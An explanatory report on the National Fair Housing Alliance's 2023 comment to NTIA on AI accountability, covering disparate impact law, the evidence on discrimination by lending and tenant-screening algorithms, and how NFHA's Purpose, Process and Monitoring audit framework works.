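# The National Fair Housing Alliance's 2023 comment to NTIA on AI accountability

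## What did NTIA ask in 2023, and why did a fair housing group answer?

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) is a US civil rights organisation and the trade association of the country's local fair housing groups. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public how to hold AI systems to account. NFHA responded that June with a written comment on algorithmic discrimination, in which software that scores renters and borrowers can shut people out along lines such as race, sex or disability. It argued that audits of such software should be compulsory and offered its own audit method, Purpose, Process and Monitoring, as a model.

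NTIA advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, so it is an unusual place to bring a housing complaint. It does not regulate landlords, lenders or the companies that sell them software, and it cannot order audits. It can ask questions and publish its conclusions from the answers. It does this formally through a request for comment, a published notice that lists the questions, sets a deadline and opens a public file that anyone may contribute to. Agencies also take comments on draft regulations, but in this case NTIA had no draft and promised only a report.

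### The notice of 13 April 2023

NTIA published the notice in the government's daily gazette, the Federal Register (2023), and gave the public until 12 June to answer 34 questions. It wanted to know how outsiders could get reliable evidence that an AI system is legal, effective, safe and otherwise trustworthy. It called this evidence "assurance" and focused mainly on audits, assessments and certifications as ways to provide it. NTIA conceded that people don't use these terms consistently. An "assessment" often means an organisation's internal review of its own system, and an "audit" often means an outsider's check against accepted benchmarks at one point in time, but either can be internal or external. Some auditors have the company's help and full access to the model, while others test it from outside without permission.

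NTIA's request covered AI in the narrow sense and any other automated system that could meaningfully affect people's "rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services". That includes chatbots, but also the plain statistical scores that landlords buy from tenant screening companies, which check rental applicants. NTIA named housing and finance among the fields where such systems already affect people's lives. In a footnote, it also cited a January 2023 Justice Department filing in a Fair Housing Act case over algorithm-based tenant screening.

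Several of NTIA's questions dealt directly with whether audits should be compulsory. NTIA asked whether accountability practices can have "meaningful impact in the absence of legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds" (question 1e), which existing laws requiring an audit or assessment work best and worst (question 14), and how to fit accountability measures, voluntary or mandatory, to the risk of the system (question 17). It also asked whether the lack of a federal AI law is a barrier to accountability (question 26), and whether regulation should mandate accountability measures, what a federal law should contain and which agencies should enforce it (question 30). NTIA said it "particularly" sought views on a list of commentators' proposals, which began with mandatory impact assessments and audits.

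It had precedents to cite. New York City had passed a law requiring bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, Colorado required insurers to test their predictive models for unfair discrimination, and the European Union was drafting its AI Act. None of these was a general American rule for housing or credit. The closest equivalent for banks was 2011 Federal Reserve guidance, which called for "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" of the models they rely on.

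Several of NTIA's questions touched on discrimination. In question 3a, NTIA listed as one possible goal of accountability that a system "does not substantially contribute to harmful discrimination against people", and asked how far that goal might trade off against others, such as privacy. This trade-off arises in lending and renting because an auditor needs to know or estimate applicants' race to measure a racial gap. Question 4 concerned collective harms, including harm to marginalised communities. In question 16, NTIA asked when in a system's life an audit should happen, and quoted research that found bias in the choice of data, the choice of model and even the decision to use AI at all.

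In the notice, NTIA also raised possible drawbacks of accountability measures. It asked in question 7 whether some measures might hinder trustworthy AI or burden American developers, and in question 28 what audits cost and who should pay. It also warned that an audit that is too narrow can create a "false sense" of assurance. Another problem it described applies closely to tenant screening. When one company builds a tool and another supplies the data or uses the tool in ways the builder never intended, an auditor has to decide whose conduct to examine.

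NTIA received more than 1,440 comments. According to its eventual report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), about 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organisations. Of the organisational comments, roughly 48% (about 84) came from industry, 37% (about 65) from nonprofit advocacy groups, presumably including NFHA, and 15% from research bodies. These shares don't measure public opinion, because the commenters chose to take part.

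### How NFHA came to algorithms

NFHA was founded in 1988 and is based in Washington. Its core members are private, nonprofit, local organisations that take complaints from people who believe a landlord, lender or agent discriminated against them. These groups handle the vast majority of such complaints in the country. According to NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026), the local groups and the Justice Department together processed 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before. More than 55% concerned disability. NFHA links the drop to federal attempts to cut off funding, which it says forced some groups to close temporarily and most to reduce their services. The count also excludes cases handled by the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which refused to share its data for the first time.

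A complaints system of this kind depends on people noticing discrimination. A renter turned away by an agent in person may suspect the reason, and a fair housing group can send testers of different races to the same building and compare how they are treated. But a renter rejected because of a score usually sees only the refusal. As advertising, tenant screening and mortgage underwriting moved into software, NFHA's work on housing discrimination came to include software too. In 2018 NFHA and several of its members sued Facebook, alleging that its advertising tools let landlords and brokers keep housing adverts from families with children and other protected groups. The company settled the following year. NFHA published its audit framework in February 2022, and it now has a Responsible AI Lab under Michael Akinwumi, its chief AI officer. So when NTIA published its questions, NFHA already had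 an answer to them, as well as its own auditing method to promote.

### The law the comment rests on

The two main federal laws against discrimination in housing and lending both cover mortgages. The Fair Housing Act, Title VIII of the Civil Rights Act of 1968, bars discrimination in the sale, rental or financing of homes, and in related activities, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status (chiefly, having children) or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers all types of credit, including business loans, and its protected grounds differ somewhat, with age and marital status among them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B, which covers everything from the standards a lender uses to judge creditworthiness to denial, servicing and collection.

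Lawyers distinguish two ways of breaking these laws. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when a landlord refuses a family because it is Black, or a lender feeds applicants' sex into its model and charges women more. Under disparate impact, a policy that looks neutral can be unlawful, even without any intent to discriminate, if it disproportionately burdens a protected group and its user cannot justify it. Disparate impact matters a great deal for algorithms because a model that leaves out race can still reject Black applicants far more often if it uses inputs that track race closely, such as eviction records or postcodes.

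A 2013 HUD regulation set out a test for disparate impact in which the burden of proof passes back and forth between the two sides. In an invented example, a landlord rejects everyone with a credit score under 650, which excludes 40% of Black applicants and 20% of White ones.

1. The applicant has to prove that the cut-off causes the disparity, or predictably will. A statistical gap on its own is not enough; the applicant must tie it to a particular policy.
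2. The landlord then has to prove that the cut-off is necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest", such as collecting the rent.
3. If the landlord manages that, the applicant can still win by proving that another policy with a smaller discriminatory effect would serve the same interest.

That other policy is called the less discriminatory alternative. For example, a record of past rent payments might predict missed rent as well as the credit score does, but exclude only 25% of Black applicants. According to Housing Online, a trade publisher, a policy with a discriminatory effect was unlawful if it was unnecessary to such an interest or if a less discriminatory alternative could serve that interest.

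The third step of the legal test gives a reason to require audits. A developer can often build several models from the same data that predict about equally well but reject different people. Someone who has compared them knows whether a fairer one was available, but a rejected applicant who has never seen the model can hardly prove it without obtaining the company's records in a lawsuit. A compulsory audit would produce that evidence before the system was used to reject anyone.

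Lenders are pressing a serious objection to the whole theory in court. When New Jersey adopted its own disparate impact rule, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it, arguing that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The worry is that a lender who faces liability for a racial gap will reduce it by treating applicants differently according to race. The third step lessens this concern, since it asks for a different policy that applies to everybody. But a developer who chooses among models by looking at their racial disparities is still taking race into account at the design stage, and how much of that the law allows is open to dispute.

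### Where disparate impact stands in late 2026

NFHA wrote its comment at a favourable moment. HUD had loosened the 2013 test in 2020, under the first Trump administration, with amendments that limited liability. It restored the test on 31 March 2023, two weeks before NTIA's notice (HUD, 2023). Regulation B had contained its own version, the "effects test", since 1977.

Federal policy has since reversed. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The law firm Orrick's bulletin *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026) quotes the order's central principle, that equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes". Because an executive order binds agencies but cannot amend a statute or overrule a court, its effect on housing and lending depends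 on what HUD, the CFPB and the other enforcers did next.

In September 2025, HUD first told its staff to prioritize claims of intentional discrimination, according to *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* by the National Apartment Association, a landlords' trade group. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own civil rights regulations. On 14 January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to delete its discriminatory effects regulations and leave the standard to the courts. Comments closed on 13 February. HUD does not appear to have published a final repeal, and until it does, the restored 2013 test remains in its regulations, though the department has little interest in using it.

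Private plaintiffs could still bring disparate impact suits after a final repeal. The Supreme Court held in 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, that the Fair Housing Act permits these suits, and only the Court or Congress can undo that. But plaintiffs would lose a uniform federal statement of who must prove what. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* reasonably predicts that litigation would become more complex and the protections harder to enforce.

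Credit law has changed more. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule, effective 21 July, that removed the effects test from Regulation B. The bureau's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not recognize disparate-impact liability". The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the bureau had never taken this position before, and that it adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

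The CFPB expects lenders to save on compliance and legal exposure, and perhaps to pass some of the savings on. It has no data to quantify this, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The CFPB also acknowledged that some consumers may have weaker legal protection or more difficulty getting credit.

The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the credit statute allows disparate impact claims, so neither the older reading nor the CFPB's is settled. Since 2024, federal judges have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute, and *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a guide from another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association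 of community developers sued to overturn the rule, as Rouzer (2026) announced for their lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts it as the second such suit.

Other federal enforcers have also withdrawn from disparate impact enforcement. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing such claims. Some states are moving the other way. New Jersey has its contested rule, and Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, described guidance from fourteen state attorneys general in September, who said that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that they would keep enforcing them.

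The legal options of someone turned down by an algorithm now depend largely on what they applied for. A renter or mortgage applicant can still bring a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, though probably without help from the federal government. An applicant for a car loan or credit card has only the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and any state law protections, and must first persuade a judge that the CFPB has misread the Act.

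## What did NFHA tell NTIA, and how strong was its evidence?

The text of NFHA's comment, filed in docket NTIA-2023-0005, was not available to check, and searches found no copy outside the docket. Its signatories, its exact wording on compulsory audits and the list of questions it answered are therefore unconfirmed, and nothing below comes from it. NFHA's *Request for Information on AI Risks and Modernization in Financial Services* (2026), a letter of 14 August to the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, ends with a list of more than twenty relevant papers, comments and statements going back to 2019, but the list does not include the NTIA comment.

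The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wrote *NTIA Request for Comment on AI Accountability* (2023), dated 12 June. It is easy to mistake for NFHA's comment because it lists Lisa Rice, NFHA's president, among civil rights leaders ahead of the letter. NFHA's own position has to come from what it published shortly before and after that date.

### From voluntary adoption to a legal requirement

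Six weeks before NTIA's deadline, NFHA called on every company that builds or uses automated systems to voluntarily adopt its Purpose, Process and Monitoring (PPM) framework. It made the request in a press release of 28 April, *NFHA Supports Federal Government's Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination* (2023). It also recommended two other voluntary frameworks, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) and the White House's AI Bill of Rights. NFHA did not ask for a law to enforce any of the three.

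By January 2024 NFHA wanted legislation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Housing*, testimony to a Senate banking subcommittee, Rice (2024) urged Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law. The heading of one recommendation included "Requiring Auditing Requirements for AI and Automated Decisions in Housing and Lending", but the text under it was weaker. Rice wrote that developers must consider bias at every stage, from choosing data to monitoring the finished system, and that Congress "can use tools like" NIST's framework and PPM. Rice did not specify who would carry out the audits, how often, whether the results would be public or what would happen to a company that failed an audit.

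Rice's requests to regulators were more specific. Rice wanted every agency that enforces the housing and credit laws to tell lenders that a discriminatory model is illegal even if an outside vendor built it. Rice also wanted regulators to check that lenders have working systems for catching discrimination, say which testing methods regulators accept, and use their full range of powers, from confidential agreements to public enforcement. Rice asked for explanations of automated decisions and for more loan-level data, stripped of personal details, so that outsiders could look for disparities. Rice (2024) cited PPM again in testimony to the House that July.

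NFHA's definition of AI would make any such law very broad. Rice defines AI as any computerised mechanism that finds patterns in data, analyses data by logic or fixed rules, or generates patterns. That includes an ordinary credit score and a landlord's automated cut-off. There is good reason for this breadth, since a crude rule can exclude people as effectively as a neural network. But an audit mandate would then cover thousands of simple tools, and the testimony includes no estimate of the cost.

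### The harms and the evidence for them

Most of Rice's argument concerns data. Credit scores depend on what the three main credit bureaus record, and those records lack information such as rent payments. Borrowers of colour rely more on payday and subprime lenders, which often don't report good repayment to the bureaus. As a result, about a third of Black and Latino people have no credit score, according to Rice. The records do include debt collections, including those on predatory loans that lenders had steered people into. A model trained on these records can give an applicant a lower score because of how earlier lenders behaved.

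That mechanism is plausible, but the testimony does not measure how much of any particular model's racial gap it explains. The evidence on automated home valuation has a similar limit. Rice cited research that appraisers in 2021 valued homes in White neighbourhoods nearly 250% higher than similar homes in similar Black neighbourhoods. That research compared appraisals, and Rice inferred that software using those figures would repeat the disparity. The evidence on rent-setting software is weaker still. Rice noted that rents had risen 24% in three years and that the Justice Department had intervened in litigation against RealPage, the leading vendor. But the litigation was about competition law, and a general rise in rents doesn't show how much of the increase the software caused or which renters it affected.

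NFHA's own cases are more concrete because they concern identifiable systems that somebody examined. NFHA sued the insurer Prudential over a scoring system that, according to NFHA's analysis, charged Black homeowners more than their risk explained. Finding a less discriminatory alternative took a lawsuit and NFHA's expert witness, who devised a scoring method that produced a smaller disparity. NFHA also found that the property company Redfin offered "No Service" more often for homes in non-White areas. Redfin settled in 2022 and changed its minimum-price policy. Both accounts come from one side of a dispute, and a settlement doesn't establish liability.

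Rice's testimony also described benefits of algorithms, including software that finds discriminatory adverts and lending models that use rent and cash-flow records to give credit to people without a conventional score. Rice conceded that it was unclear how lenders were using large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

### Where does the $765 million come from?

Rice testified that Black and Latino borrowers overpay $765 million each year because of "biased risk-based pricing systems". Rice presented this as a finding about fintech lenders, which use algorithms where traditional lenders use loan officers. The finding matters because automated lending is no longer niche. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) reported in *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* that 45% of the largest US mortgage lenders offered loans online or through an app.

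The figure comes from *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2019), by Bartlett, Morse and two colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. Their method depends on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee mortgages. These companies take on the risk that the borrower defaults and charge for it according to the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The lender therefore has no credit-risk reason to charge two borrowers in the same category different rates. When Black or Latino borrowers paid more than other borrowers in their category, the researchers counted the gap as discrimination.

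Bartlett and colleagues found a gap of 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on loans to buy a home and 3.6 on refinancing. On a $300,000 mortgage, that is roughly $237 and $108 a year. The national total of $765 million is large because there are so many loans. In their slides, they estimated that each extra basis point costs minority borrowers $160 million a year, so the total implies an average gap of about 4.8 basis points, which is between the two results.

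But the $765 million covers lenders in general, not just those that use algorithms. The researchers also did not trace it to biased estimates of risk, which their method was designed to exclude. They suggested that lenders' algorithms may set higher prices where competition is weak, or for borrowers who are less likely to shop around. The figure was also out of date when Rice gave it to the Senate. Two years earlier, the *Journal of Financial Economics* had published a version of the paper, *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022), that put the cost at over $450 million a year, about two-fifths less.

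Rice also omitted a result that favours software. In the 2019 version, Bartlett and colleagues estimated that discrimination accounted for 0.74 million to 1.3 million rejections of minority applicants from 2009 to 2015, but they found that fintech lenders did not discriminate in approvals. The published results on price are mixed. Fintech lenders' price gaps were similar to other lenders' on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller on mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration in 2009–2015 and on its refinancing loans in 2018–2019.

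Borrowers can pay an upfront fee to lower their interest rate, so a gap in rates may not equal a gap in total cost. We also can't use loans from 2009 to 2019 to determine how the models that lenders use in 2026 behave.

The study still supports part of NFHA's case, because it shows that automating a loan does not by itself remove a racial gap in price. That is a fair reason to test both fintech lenders and lenders with human loan officers, whose gaps were as large or larger. The researchers found the gap in what lenders charged after accounting for credit risk, so an audit confined to the model that predicts default could pass a lender that overcharges Black borrowers.

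In its August 2026 letter, NFHA cited more recent research that bears on whether audits need to be compulsory. *The Fair Lending Model*, a 2026 conference paper by Emily Black, Miranda Bogen and colleagues, examines how lenders run their fairness programmes. According to NFHA, the paper documented that much of the effective work depended on regulators' expectations and supervision. If lenders tested their models because bank examiners expected it, appeals for voluntary adoption look like a poor substitute. But the finding also suggests that a determined supervisor can get lenders to do a good deal of testing without a new audit law.

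### Tenant screening and the SafeRent case

NFHA had less evidence on tenant screening. On 30 May 2023, two weeks before the NTIA deadline, it filed a comment on tenant screening with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the CFPB. According to Rice's later testimony, NFHA cited research that screening by criminal, credit and eviction history disproportionately harms people of colour, immigrants, disabled renters and people who pay with housing vouchers. That research concerns the inputs to a screening score, and the testimony includes no measured disparity for any company's actual score.

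Secrecy is part of the explanation. Rice complained that screening companies don't disclose what data they use, how they design and test their models, or how well the scores predict anything. If so, outsiders cannot measure the bias. This is a strong argument for giving auditors access, but it isn't evidence of how much bias they would find.

Advocates often repeat that 90% of landlords use tenant screening tools, but the origin of this figure is untraced. It could have come through The Markup, a news organisation whose reporting on tenant screening NFHA (2022) cited in a statement about its technology work. Rice didn't give the figure in Senate testimony, saying only that landlords "sometimes" buy products that score or judge applicants. A landlord who reads a credit report is also screening a tenant, so a count of landlords who run background checks would not show how many let an algorithm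 decide.

The best-known legal test is *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, the Massachusetts case in which the Justice Department submitted the filing that NTIA cited in its notice. Renters with housing vouchers sued in 2022, alleging that SafeRent's score relied on credit history and debts unrelated to renting but ignored that a voucher pays much of the rent. They argued that the score therefore disproportionately shut out Black and Hispanic applicants. Voucher holders are not a protected group under the federal Fair Housing Act, so the federal claim depended on disparate impact by race.

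SafeRent argued that the Act did not apply to it because landlords made the final decisions. In January 2023 the Justice Department and HUD, which were not parties to the case, filed a statement of interest arguing that the Act can apply to screening companies. In July the judge let the housing discrimination claims against SafeRent go ahead. The company settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and the court approved the deal in November 2024. SafeRent also agreed to stop scoring voucher applicants for five years unless an outside body validated the score.

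No court decided whether the score was discriminatory. The judge ruled at a stage when courts assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, and the case settled before a trial could test them. SafeRent therefore adds little evidence of how common biased screening is. It is more useful as an example of how audits currently come about. The settlement made outside validation a condition of scoring voucher holders, but it applied to only one company, for a limited period, and came after more than two years of litigation.

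A later case had a similar outcome. In May 2024, NFHA and two Pennsylvania housing groups filed a complaint accusing Tenant Turner, a national screening software company, of restricting voucher holders' access to homes. According to NFHA, the company settled in 2026 and agreed to correct the policies at issue.

### What NFHA has asked for since

The demand for compulsory audits became much clearer after the administration changed in 2025. NFHA's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), a coalition letter sent to the White House science office in March, said the plan "must mandate regular impact assessments and independent audits". It also asked for outside oversight as well as internal checks, enforcement against companies that did not comply, and data on impacts collected at least once a year.

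In October more than thirty organisations signed a stronger version, NFHA's *Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its central request was to "Mandate independent, third-party bias audits and impact assessments before deployment and post-deployment" wherever the stakes are high, including in jobs, public benefits and criminal justice as well as housing and lending. Companies would have to publish their overall audit findings, report how well the model performs for each protected group, and fix any civil rights problems the auditors found. The coalition also wanted federal money and contracts to depend on human oversight and a way for people to seek redress.

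The October letter offers thin evidence for its claim that industry supports this kind of regulation. One footnote quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in favour of external audits. But Altman was talking about the safety of models above a certain level of power, and hardly any tenant screening score would come from a model that powerful.

In spring 2026 NFHA turned to the rules for how the government evaluates and buys AI. It explained in *Civil rights standards are mandatory in a federal AI policy* (2026) that Congress had still not set a baseline for AI. In a March letter, it asked NIST to make tests for disparate treatment and disparate impact explicit requirements in AI evaluations. In April it asked the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to require bias audits in AI contracts, according to NFHA's *Comment Letters*. A purchasing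 rule would be narrower than the October mandate because it would bind companies that sell to the government but would not cover most landlords' software.

By August NFHA was again asking for general rules. It told the House Democrats that Congress and regulators "should use the PPM framework", NFHA's own method, to control models before and after release, and it again called independent audits essential. It did not repeat the requests to publish audit results or to require repairs, although it cited the October letter that contains them. Instead it proposed a simpler disclosure, in which a company would list the variables its model considers and either publish the list or keep it for regulators to inspect.

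NFHA has also raised the standard a model should meet. In March 2025 it wanted the government to encourage companies to search for less discriminatory algorithms. In August 2026 it described PPM as ensuring that the chosen model is the *least* discriminatory one that meets its purpose. This goes further than the disparate impact test, under which a plaintiff has to show that some better alternative exists. A developer can pick the fairest of the models it has built, but can't easily prove that it couldn't have built a fairer one.

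Most of what is new in the August letter concerns enforcement. Rice's 2024 testimony relied heavily on federal agencies that have since withdrawn from disparate impact cases, and NFHA sued one of them, the CFPB, in May 2026. In the letter, NFHA asks Congress not to give any single regulator exclusive authority over AI in housing and finance. It also wants stable funding for the private groups that bring cases, and wants developers, vendors and users to be legally responsible according to their roles. It opposes an FTC proposal to override state laws against AI bias. These requests address a weakness in the earlier ones, because a compulsory audit has little force if the only agency able to demand it has stopped investigating.

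NFHA's autumn letters had even less to do with audits. In September, NFHA and 26 other organisations asked the FTC to ban surveillance pricing, which means setting individual prices based on people's personal data. In October, NFHA and its allies asked NIST to write evaluation guides for housing and lending, and to give people affected by a system a say in what counts as an acceptable result.

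## How does the Purpose, Process and Monitoring audit work?

*Purpose, Process, and Monitoring* (Akinwumi, Rice and Sharma, 2022) describes in ten pages the audit that NFHA wants Congress and regulators to use. The audit follows a model from the decision to build it, through its development, to its daily use. Akinwumi, Rice and Sharma wrote it for credit and insurance scores, automated underwriting (software that approves or refuses loans), risk-based pricing, digital advertising and tenant screening. They expected regulators, companies, civil rights groups and academics to use it.

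PPM's stages draw on CRISP-DM, an open industry standard for running data projects, and its controls draw on 2011 Federal Reserve guidance for banks and a 2021 NIST draft about bias in AI. Akinwumi and colleagues argued that fair lending reviews had often focused on a model's individual inputs and statistical results. PPM also covers why the model was built, who built it and what happens after its release.

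### An invented tenant-screening model

An example makes the stages easier to follow. In this invented case, a company sells landlords a model that approves 60% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants. The company also has an alternative that predicts missed rent about as accurately, and approves 58% and 50%. A common way to compare them is the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the disadvantaged group ÷ approval rate of the advantaged group

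| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 600 of 1,000 | 420 of 1,000 | 0.70 |
| Alternative | 580 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.86 |

In PPM, Akinwumi and colleagues tell auditors to examine "fairness metrics", including potential disparate impact, but don't specify a metric or formula. The ratio is a sensible choice because lenders already use it. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors, some of whom named the ratio as a standard test.

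Lenders also use the standardised mean difference, which works better for scores and prices than for yes-or-no decisions. It is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary. If White applicants average 640 and Black applicants 610 on a score with a standard deviation of 100, the standardised mean difference is 0.3.

The four-fifths rule, by which many people would fail a ratio of 0.70 and pass one of 0.86, comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which concern hiring. In *A Conceptual Introduction to Machine Learning*, slides for an NFHA briefing on PPM, Saleh (2022) sorted US mortgage lending into ratios under 80%, from 80 to 90% and over 90%. But the 80% line is no safe harbour in housing law, so a landlord with a ratio of 0.86 can still lose a disparate impact case. A ratio of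 0.70 does not prove a violation either. With only 50 applicants in each group, 30 and 21 approvals would give that ratio, but a gap that large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time.

The ratio can also hide large differences in rejection rates when a model approves most people. A model that approves 98% of one group and 90% of another has a ratio of 0.92, but it rejects the second group five times as often.

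### Purpose

An auditor starts by asking what the developers are trying to achieve, whose interests the model serves, how those interests will be measured, and what the algorithm optimises. A lending model that minimises defaults, for example, may differ from one that maximises profit. The auditor then asks how well the data represent the problem, and whether the variables are representative across race, sex and age. The company should have defined the model's intended use, chosen measures of performance and fairness, and worked out how any cut-off score affects fairness. Akinwumi and colleagues don't list the documents that would answer these questions, but a project specification, a data inventory and instructions to landlords would be obvious ones.

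In the invented case, the auditor would ask what the model predicts. If the developers trained it on eviction filings, it predicts landlords' decisions to go to court as well as tenants' failure to pay. The auditor would also check the cut-off. The alternative model approves 1,080 of the 2,000 applicants and the current model approves 1,020, so the alternative's better ratio may come partly from approving more people. A fair comparison would set both models to approve the same number.

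The most serious finding at this stage would be that nobody should build the system. Akinwumi and colleagues accept that some systems are too harmful to put into use, but they don't say how an auditor should identify them.

### Process

The second stage covers how the developers built the model and has five parts. In the first, the auditor checks whether the teams are diverse and trained in fair housing, privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. This check may help explain why a team missed a problem, but it can't show whether the model is biased.

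In the data assessment, the developers must justify how they chose the variables, and the auditor reviews two reports. A data imbalance report shows how each variable is distributed across the outcome that the model predicts and, where the data exist, across protected groups. A missingness report shows where data are missing. If 5% of White applicants but 25% of Black applicants had no credit score, for example, the auditor would need to know whether the screening model counted a missing score against applicants. The auditor also checks that the data used to train the model and the data held back to test it have similar patterns.

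In the model assessment, the auditor reviews the algorithm, its settings and any fairness constraints. Akinwumi and colleagues want to see the results of tests for proxies, variables that stand in for a protected characteristic, but they don't specify a test. Lenders' practice suggests what such a test might involve. According to Black and colleagues, reviewers commonly ask whether a variable has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, then check how closely it correlates with race or another protected characteristic. Some lenders keep red, yellow and green lists of variables.

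The auditor also requests "any information showing" that the chosen model is the least discriminatory one that meets the design objective. This is the hardest request for the screening company, which would have to explain why it kept a model with a ratio of 0.70 when it already has one with a ratio of 0.86. The request is milder than the guarantee in the National Fair Housing Alliance's August 2026 letter.

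PPM doesn't specify how hard a company must search for a fairer model or how much accuracy it must give up. Most of the people who discussed this with Black and colleagues reported removing one variable at a time and retraining the model. A few described building thousands of models and choosing the fairest one whose performance was within 1–2% of the best. Other firms refused to accept any loss in performance. Suppose the current screening model scores 0.80 on AUC, a measure of how well it ranks people who pay above people who don't, and the alternative scores 0.79, a loss of about 1.3%. A company that tolerates a 2% loss would adopt the alternative and a company that tolerates none would reject it, but both could produce the paperwork for a PPM audit.

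NFHA's researchers have since proposed a low-effort way to start the search. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) compared five common types of model on 2021 mortgage data instead of tuning one type at length, and argued that a company could do this within its normal development process. They also concluded that fairness metrics alone are not enough to choose a model and that the company has to weigh the trade-offs in context, which is realistic but leaves even more to the company's judgement.

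The outcome assessment tests the final model against the goals set in the Purpose stage. The auditor compares the model's accuracy and fairness on training and test data, looks at conditions that might strain it, and reviews explanations for individual predictions. Akinwumi and colleagues suggest sampling from the top and bottom tenths of predictions, with all racial groups included. This would be a poor sample for the screening model, which approves about half of its applicants. Its borderline cases are in the middle, where applicants are most likely to get a different decision from the alternative.

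Finally, the auditor documents the model's assumptions and the uses it is unsuitable for. For example, a score developed on data from tenants who pay all their own rent should carry a warning about voucher holders, whose treatment was the issue in the SafeRent case.

In this stage, auditors judge whether the data are sufficiently representative and whether the model meets its objectives. Akinwumi and colleagues give no number for either.

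### Monitoring

Once the model is in use, the auditor checks whether the people it scores still resemble those in the training data. Changes in what information is missing can harm consumers and make predictions worse. Akinwumi and colleagues come closest to defining a trigger when they warn about a "statistically significant difference" in missingness. But in a database of millions of applicants, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

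They also name two measures of drift, the feature stability index for a single input and the population stability index (PSI) for the model's predictions. They don't give the formula, but the usual one for PSI is:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ ÷ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of applicants in score band i during training, and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose that in training 20% of applicants had low scores, 30% had medium scores and 50% had high scores, and that the shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%. The PSI is 0.041 + 0 + 0.022, or about 0.063. By a common industry rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 counts as stable.

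That result could be misleading, because every applicant who dropped into the low band might be Black. So the auditor also compares fairness measures before and after release. If the screening company adopted the alternative and its ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.75 within six months, the auditor would look for the cause and recommend whether to retrain, patch or retire the model. Akinwumi and colleagues don't say how large a fall should lead to any of these steps.

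This stage also covers security. One risk is a membership inference attack, in which an outsider works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The auditor reviews defences such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect what the system reveals.

### Could a regulator enforce it?

PPM would be hard to enforce as written, because it has no criteria for when a model fails. Two competent auditors could examine the same screening model and disagree about whether 0.70 was acceptable. This matters less when a company uses PPM as an internal checklist than when it faces a legal penalty and needs to know what it has to do.

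Several practitioners whom Black and colleagues interviewed were eager for regulators to set an acceptable numerical threshold, and one lawyer complained that there were still no concrete metrics. But a fixed threshold would give companies a reason to stop looking for fairer models once they met it, and would fit poorly with a legal test that has no numerical cut-off. A regulator could instead require companies to document their search and explain in writing why they rejected any fairer model. PPM's questions would support such a rule, although someone would still have to define an adequate search.

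PPM also has no rule about who may conduct the audit. A developer could audit its own model or hire a consultant who wanted repeat business. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, whose slides accompanied Saleh's at NFHA's briefing, argued that audits must be independent and adversarial, and that the government should therefore often conduct them. He noted that financial auditing also relies on legal liability for auditors who commit fraud and on direct government oversight. NFHA's later demands for independent audits partly address this objection. *NFHA's AI Policy Principles* (July 2026) also calls for access to companies' internal information but does not mention PPM.

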